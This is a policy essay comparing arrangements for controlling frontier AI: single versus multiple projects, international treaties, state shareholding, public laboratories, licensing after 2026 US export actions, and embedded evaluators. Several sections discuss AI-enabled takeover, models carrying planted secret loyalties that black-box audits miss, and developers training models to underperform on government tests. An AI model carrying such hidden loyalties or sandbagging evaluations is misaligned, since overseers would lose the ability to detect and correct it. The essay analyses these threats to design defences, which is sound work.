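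Having several projects puts more people in a position to attempt a takeover, so it is not automatically safer than having one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project's leader has a 2% chance of attempting one. With one project and a 50% success rate, the risk is 1%. With five projects, the chance of an attempt is roughly 10%, so the risk is lower only if rivalry cuts the success rate below about 10%. That seems plausible if the rivals are nearly equal, since none could overpower the rest, but not if one of them is a year ahead.

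Forethought expects the lead to grow because training costs are rising and a company whose AI speeds up its own research may improve faster than its rivals. If so, a market with several companies could become a private monopoly without anyone planning it.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines what would change if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.

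A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might have slowed the companies anyway. Rivalry also has benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers or trying to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China might find a pause hard to defend.

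A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on the government's best defences. But it would be a more tempting target, and spies might start earlier and try harder. Hadshar and Davidson don't see why the government couldn't provide or require strong security at several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, in three ways:

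- It would remove the competitors who have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the single project would have more resources than any of them had.
- The rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep customers.
- The project would become more closely tied to the government. There is only one president, who can be far more involved in one project than in five.

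A well-designed project could reduce these effects. For instance, it might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and its charter might forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson note that the project could reverse such policies once it was powerful, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stress their uncertainty. They could be wrong if only a merged project could protect its models from theft, if regulators failed to slow a race between companies, or if China could not speed up in response. Their judgement also assumes that the risk from misalignment is fairly low, less than 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept a greater danger of tyranny in exchange for a slower, more careful project. They also think that doing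 either arrangement well rather than badly matters more than the choice between one project and several.

Davidson later went further, telling Filan that a very carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with 2025, when almost nothing constrained the companies, though he thought several well-regulated projects would be better still. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which proposes seven safeguards for a US government project, also treats careful design as essential.

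### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for government control in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, will be the most powerful military technology yet. Democracies put the military under elected governments, so he finds it strange to leave such a weapon to the head of a start-up. He thinks company heads might gain the power to overthrow the US government, and that employees could go rogue unnoticed because the companies have few internal controls.

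He also argues that no private company can protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He thinks the most dangerous period would require quick decisions on ambiguous evidence, more like fighting a war than writing regulations.

His best argument is that courts, elections, constitutional limits and the habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, whereas the special structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". The United States keeps its nuclear weapons under government control rather than dividing them among rival companies. He would also add safeguards to the government project, including a role for Congress, Senate confirmation of its main officials and an alliance with other democracies.

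Some of those institutions worked because people staffed them, which weakens the argument. Aschenbrenner himself lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government, and Forethought expects AI to remove this check. A long record of human soldiers obeying the constitution is little evidence of what machines would do. Courts and Congress would still exist, but they have usually relied on officials to carry out their decisions.

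His main claim, which he describes as a forecast, is that there will be some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the state rather than full nationalisation. By December 2026 Washington had restricted Anthropic's models and bought from its rivals, but had not merged the companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is inevitable. They think rising costs point to fewer projects but not necessarily one, and that the government can work closely with several contractors, as it does for fighter aircraft.

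*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares company projects, a national project and a US-led project with allies. It finds that a national project may be the most secure but could undermine democracy. An allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company's, and it would be easier to see as legitimate because several elected governments would be accountable for it.

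### If the first developer came to govern the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to involve several governments. Whoever first builds AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. If that AI improved itself very quickly, the project might gain such an advantage in industry, weapons and strategy that no other country could resist it. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

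If so, how the project is organized would matter a great deal. Corporate boards were not designed to govern people, and a company's AI might obey the chief executive or largest shareholders. Democratic governments have more experience of governing and more legitimacy. Forethought adds that a government would probably seize such a company anyway, in haste and without involving other countries. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

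The argument depends on a sudden, lasting and concentrated burst of progress. Forethought holds its conclusions weakly and says they show only what this scenario favours, not what would be best all things considered. One of its other points favours private development. Forethought considers a company the least likely of the possible developers to become a world government, because the company's own state starts with far more force and can monitor it and intervene. No one has the same power over a national project, although foreign governments might threaten it. Someone who mainly fears a world government of any kind could reasonably prefer a company under a strong state.

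Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that many governments set up to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI should be trained to value or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

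The treaty is also meant to prevent the strongest member from taking all the power. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders could switch off the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. This is a real check, but it would be weakest once the system was running, because the weights have to be put back together to run the model. An American president willing to break the treaty would also have troops near half the machines. Forethought tentatively considers the project the most desirable feasible option, but still worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and a greater concentration of power than under well-regulated companies.

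### Bostrom's shareholders

Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would keep AGI inside companies but sell their shares to investors worldwide. Foreign citizens and governments could buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and powerful people everywhere would then have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights, and that rival countries would feel less need to race or sabotage. The model could work with one company or several, and he takes no side on which is better.

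Its main protection against abuse is what he calls a dual veto. A dangerous use of a private model would need approval from both the company and the state, whereas a government project needs only the government's approval. In 2026, Anthropic used such a veto over military uses, and the government used one over exports.

But a veto can stop only what its holder knows about, so it offers little protection against an executive's secret plot. It is also weak when there are several companies, as the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI showed. Bostrom similarly argues that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, another may sell it. A sole supplier's veto could be effective, but a company that powerful would itself threaten the state. The two parts of Bostrom's protection therefore conflict, because having fewer companies strengthens the corporate veto but weakens the protection against any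 one company.

### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom also argues that selling shares would spread influence more equally than an American government project would. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a US-only project, even if every American had an equal stake.

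If a fraction p of the world's people hold everything, and the Gini coefficient among them is g, the world's coefficient is 1 − p(1 − g). Americans are 4.2% of humanity, and g is zero if they hold equal stakes, so the second number is 0.958.

The figure for shares is much less certain. Bostrom starts from the coefficient for global wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because rich Americans own an even larger part of the stock market than of wealth in general. But many people own no shares. If a fifth of the world's people owned shares, directly or through a fund, and the coefficient among them were 0.8, the formula would give 0.96 and the gap would disappear.

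Even an accurate figure would say little about power:

- It counts people, not the quality of government. China has about 17% of the world's population, so a Chinese state project in which every citizen had an equal stake would score 0.83, better than Bostrom's model. Few would expect citizens to have such a stake in practice.
- It barely registers a dictatorship. If one American controlled the US project, the coefficient would rise only from 0.96 to 1.00, a smaller change than the gap between Bostrom's two models at the lower end of his estimate.
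- It measures shares, not votes. In Bostrom's own illustration some shares carry 1,000 votes. If one share in a hundred were of this kind and the rest carried one vote each, that single share would have 91% of the votes.

Forethought's note on world government uses a different scale, on which each tenfold increase in the number of people represented counts equally. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters is eight steps, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one. On this scale, avoiding dictatorship matters far more than including foreigners, while using the Gini coefficient suggests nearly the reverse. Forethought's scale is better suited to questions about coups, and the Gini coefficient to questions about who gets the profits.

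### Who could find a hidden loyalty

Opacity affects the four arrangements differently, because finding a secret loyalty takes expertise and access. In a single state project, the people with the most expertise would work for the project they had to check, and secrecy rules could deny everyone else access. Forethought adds that the project would probably use its own AI to inspect its models, and that this AI might have the same secret loyalty. An independent auditor with weaker AI could also miss the loyalty.

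A single dominant company would create much the same gap in expertise. The state could order the company to open its files, and its staff would be freer to talk than officials with security clearances. But government inspectors would have to rely on weaker tools than the company's, or on tools it had supplied.

If there are several private projects, rivals are the outsiders most likely to recognise a subtle fault, but they can usually test only one another's public products. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found, as the earlier auditing experiments did, that auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the planted loyalties, even when they knew whom the models served, while checks of the training data reliably found the planted material. A company will not show its training data to a competitor unless a law or a customer requires it to, so competition alone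 probably won't expose a hidden loyalty.

Governments have reason to demand that access and to keep more than one supplier. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a government with only one capable vendor "would have no leverage". Davidson suggests that two companies could audit each other's models for secret loyalties, and that an army could let one company's AI steer a robot and another's shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. These checks work only if the systems are independent, and companies that trained on the same data or hired the same engineers might share a weakness.

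Rival state laboratories could go further, since a government can order them to open their files to each other. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's weapon designs. Such reviews would be a good defence against a disloyal director, but a president could tell both laboratories to stop them. Allied governments in a joint project would be harder to silence, provided the treaty gave their inspectors the training data and the governments had experts to study it.

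None of this would help much against a president who openly demanded obedient AI systems, because there would be no secret to find. Rival suppliers might make such a demand easier to meet, since the president would need only one of them to agree. Forethought proposes dividing command of military AI among many officers, or requiring several of them to approve large operations, so that a president would again have to persuade people.

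## Mixed arrangements and what each can check

Governments can divide control over AI companies, just as they can divide command over armies. They can leave part of the control with the owners and give the rest to officials, shareholders, allies or inspectors. Each division makes some abuses harder, but it usually also gives someone new an opportunity for abuse.

### Control that grows one lever at a time

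In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the United States was unlikely to launch a new Manhattan Project for AI. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding, some of its companies were among the largest in the world, and American politicians generally preferred competition to state enterprise. Cheng and Katzke instead expected soft nationalisation, in which officials would use whichever levers a particular threat seemed to require and take over a company completely only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of levers, including share purchases, security rules, staff vetting, and limits on customers and uses.

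Events in 2026 mostly support the forecast. The government forced one company's models off the market, asked another company to hold back a release, blacklisted a supplier and discussed buying shares, but it did not take over any developer. Cheng and Katzke were less accurate about the methods. They expected officials to choose legally and politically workable measures and leave commercial uses fairly free. Instead, the administration intervened in particular companies without clear rules, an approach Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy", and its most drastic step cut off ordinary customers.

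The forecast also has a weakness that events in 2026 did not test. Its reasons for doubting full nationalisation are cost, law and ideology, which would matter much less to a president who believed that a company was about to build something more powerful than the state.

### The June order and the nineteen-day shutdown

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Just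 Security points out that a president needs a statute to create a licensing system, and the order did not rely on one.

Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said other public models could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

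Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so the next company in this position has little idea what the government would ask of it.

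On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limited release. The administration reportedly approved a general release on 8 July.

### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps add up to licensing. A company that has just watched a rival lose its main product will probably treat a request as an order. The center leans left, but critics on the right see the events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary pre-approval regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

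The word "licensing" overstates the government's legal power in one respect. Export controls apply to foreigners, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check. A company could also sue, but a lawsuit might well take longer than nineteen days, and its customers would go elsewhere in the meantime.

Few people outside the government know what the framework requires. Officials briefed a handful of invited firms in August and told them the framework would stay unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether they took part in one, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, a later article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers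 and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of the few testers that still publishes its findings.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that published *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued on 1 September for documents about those rules. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework takes up seven pages, and another 28 records are messages telling AI laboratories which partners the government has cleared for early access. The government cited national security, confidential customer lists and legal advice, among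 other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but still withheld the key documents.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. A developer who knew the government's hacking tests in advance could train a model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to cheat on emissions tests. A White House spokesperson went further in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, saying that the government would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. That is a poor reason to hide how much notice a company gets, how it can appeal or who may become a trusted partner, since knowing those rules would not help anyone cheat.

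The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and used to publish its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI in June to halt its public assessments while they put the executive order into effect.

This case-by-case control can stop a company from releasing a model that officials think is dangerous. It has much less effect on models the company keeps in-house, because the 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners. It also lets officials abuse the approval process. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or approving a company in which the president's family has invested while delaying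 its competitor. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, at first for good reasons and later to restrict speech. Nobody has shown that any of this has happened, but outsiders would probably not find out if it did.

### What a lawful licence would need

Most critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

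Under the Atlantic Council's more detailed version, the Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be and how much notice the company gets. CAISI would do the testing, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before cutting off a widely used model, the government would have to find that it was causing broad, continuing harm, and the responsible committees of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal.

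The 30-day limit would not have affected the June shutdown, which lasted nineteen days. The written finding would have mattered much more, because officials would have had to respond to Anthropic's claim that the demonstrated ability was already common, and do so within two days, in front of legislators who could call witnesses. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if doing so can trigger a shutdown, so the threshold for a review should not depend on what they volunteer.

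A licence also requires people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. Such a rule restrains companies only to the extent that the agency can finish its evaluations on time. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could leave the agency's testing posts unfilled.

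Licensing can begin before a model exists. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes rules that would start by requiring notice of each very large training run and could grow to require advance approval. The developer would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Because the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, this method could expose a secret project but could not show whether a model from a declared project had a secret loyalty.

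A public licensing law would in effect make Bostrom's dual veto by company and state a legal requirement. Abuse would still be possible if a government wanted it and a company was willing to supply it.

### The state as shareholder

Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company, while OpenAI reportedly offered 5%. According to the R Street Institute, senior officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about shares or a portion of the profits. The administration had already taken stakes in about a dozen companies in other industries within a year.

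These plans appeal mainly because they would bring in money for the public. They do little to prevent misuse unless the shares carry votes, and a government with half the votes in a company would come close to running it.

A state shareholder also has conflicting interests, because the same government would regulate the company and buy its products. As a shareholder it gains from higher profits, as a regulator it may have to impose costs that reduce them, and as a customer it wants low prices and few restrictions on use. It would also regulate the company's competitors and could treat them more harshly.

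Suppose inspectors find a fault in a model, and withdrawing it would cost the company $10 billion in profit. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it would lose $2.1 billion even if it owned no shares. With a 5% stake it would lose about $2.5 billion, and with a 50% stake about $6 billion. By this rough measure, a small stake hardly changes the government's motives. The political effect may be larger, because officials probably watch a share price more closely than one company's tax payments.

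Part ownership might have restrained the government in its dispute with Anthropic, because a Treasury that held half the company would have borne half the cost of blacklisting it. But the Treasury could also have used its votes to replace the directors who refused the Pentagon's terms, with no lawsuit and much less publicity.

One remedy is a ring-fenced fund, which collects dividends for the public but gives ministers no say over the companies. Norway's oil fund comes fairly close. The central bank manages it under published rules, it may hold no more than 10% of any listed company, and it announces how it votes. A fund like this would prevent a minister from choosing an AI company's directors. The Treasury would still gain when AI shares rose, so the regulator's conflict of interest would remain, though a fund that held shares in every major developer would at least have no reason to favour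 one. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes, which raise money without giving officials shares to use as leverage.

A ring-fenced fund needs only an ordinary financial audit. The fund can check who gets rich from AI, but its managers would learn no more about what the models do than any other investor.

### Public laboratories

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would go further if OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the financial markets. They think the government should then bail the companies out and run them for the public, splitting each in two. The research half would work like the national laboratories, and Congress would supervise it more closely than investors have. The data centres would work like public utilities, with regulated rates. Advertisers would not fund the models.

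The condition had not been met by December 2026. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised a record sum, although technology shares had fallen sharply. A takeover after a collapse would be cheaper, and it would partly solve Hart's problem of the indispensable manager. Schneier and Sanders would cut salaries to civil-service levels and let unhappy researchers leave, which is less dangerous when the remaining private laboratories cannot pay much either. But if only these two companies failed, Google and Meta could hire the researchers who left.

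Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a related case at Vanderbilt University in 2024 on national security grounds. They want the government to build and operate some AI so that it does not depend on a few contractors for a critical technology. Public and private developers would then exist side by side, as public and private universities do.

Thierer objects to all state ownership because officials would have to decide which companies deserve support and which applications are acceptable. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that a government would have picked them. He also quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation and fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". That fear is reasonable if the government has a monopoly, but much less so if a public laboratory is one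 among several private ones, because users who distrusted its answers could compare them with a competitor's. Nationalising two of the leading developers at once, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would be closer to the case Thierer describes.

A public laboratory would have less commercial reason to exploit its users, but ministers would be tempted to interfere with its models' answers. Outsiders would therefore need to see the system prompts, the training rules and every change to them. Schneier and Sanders say that public models could be "open, transparent and responsive". Swiss public institutions showed that this is possible in 2025, when they released Apertus with published weights and documented training data. But Apertus is far less capable than frontier models, and publishing a frontier model's weights would also give the model to hackers and foreign police forces. As a public model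 became more dangerous, the government would have more reason to close it, even though the public would have more need to inspect it.

### Projects with partners

A single government project would need stronger safeguards than a public laboratory with competitors. Most of the safeguards that its advocates and critics propose bring in people the president cannot easily dismiss, such as members of Congress, independent inspectors and allied governments.

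Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, and members would invest more only as results justified it. Later they would bring in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Countries that wanted advanced chips would have to accept common rules and inspection by an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites.

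Starting small is sensible because a government that sees its partners misbehave during the pilot can leave before it depends on them. The danger grows when the partnership absorbs the remaining projects, because the partner governments would then be the only outsiders who could expose abuse. An ally that risked losing its chips or American military protection might keep quiet.

Checking that no member was running a secret project would be easier. Belfield notes that each item on the list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies. A frontier training run in 2030 might use as much electricity as a city of a million people. The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power in a few places. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways of spreading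 training over many sites, would greatly weaken the case for it.

### Evaluators inside private companies

The remaining approach puts inspectors inside the companies without changing who owns them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

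Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the companies
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor
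- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further

Unlike the June order, the plan covers models that are never released. The waiting period could also help against a secret loyalty by giving inspectors time to examine a model before it could pass the loyalty on. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

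A longer wait slows laboratories down. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait would equal a quarter to a half of a lead that size. He would defend the lead by tightening controls on chips.

Evaluators can report only what they can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise of employee-like access for evaluators but says that the labs have not fully kept it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its own use.

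METR's redacted review showed a further weakness of access by invitation. A confidentiality agreement may forbid an evaluator from reporting that a chief executive has tampered with a model. A law could give evaluators the right to go directly to a regulator and stop companies from dismissing them for doing so. These protections would make hidden harm riskier for the owner, which can make private ownership the better choice in Hart's model.

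### Who would write the rules

Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this accusation in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that when only rich laboratories can afford to follow the rules, those laboratories get to draft them and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

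The first complaint doesn't fit the details well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, which would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would fall far below those thresholds. In November Amodei also opposed two provisions that an incumbent would normally want in a federal law: a ban on stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply.

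Airlines are a useful comparison because the United States had two regulators for them. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and decided who could fly which route. In the late 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had brought in to reform the board, concluded that it had grown so close to the airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers, and Congress did so. The Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft, survived, and Amodei names it as his model. Capture is therefore a more serious danger when a regulator decides who may compete than when it inspects.

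Inspection can also suffer from conflicts of interest. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anthropic's framework would have each developer hire at least one independent evaluator, which raises a similar worry, since an evaluator who finds too many problems may not be hired again. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team might inspect them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A levy on the developers could pay for the team without letting any of them choose its members.

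Le Pogam's complaint about unaligned officials is stronger, and the June shutdown supports it. An agency that can block models needs the public criteria, written findings and appeals that the Atlantic Council proposes, whoever runs it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders reject the whole approach and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If the ban worked, nobody could misuse such a system, but enforcing it would require the same inspection of chips and laboratories as enforcing a licence.

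### Three tests

An arrangement can fail because nobody outside sees the abuse, because those who see it lack the power to stop it, or because they would rather let it continue. Reformers tend to concentrate on the first two. The third is easy to overlook when a shareholder profits from the abuse, an ally depends on the abuser, or an evaluator hopes to be invited back. In the table, "outside" means outside the group that controls the model.

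| Arrangement | Can someone outside see abuse? | Can they stop it? | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case state control, as in 2026 | Officials see some models before release. Hardly anyone sees what the officials do. | Officials can halt a release. Courts and Congress can restrain officials, but slowly. | Officials may spare a friendly company and punish a critic. |
| Licensing under a public law | Yes, if the agency has enough testers and the law covers in-house models | Yes, and a court can overrule the agency | Usually, unless the agency grows close to the companies |
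| State stake with votes | The government's directors can see board papers. The public sees no more than before. | Yes, with enough votes | Less so when the abuse is profitable or serves the government |
| Ring-fenced fund | No more than any other investor | No | They have little reason to |
| Public laboratory beside private ones | Yes, while it stays open | Congress, courts and voters can, and users can leave | The opposition would, but the governing party might not |
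| Allied partnership | Partner governments can, if the treaty gives them the training data | Yes, if major decisions need their consent | Yes, unless they depend on the leading member |
| Private company with evaluators inside | Yes, if they can read records and training data | Only through a regulator with power to block | Yes, if the company neither chooses nor pays them |
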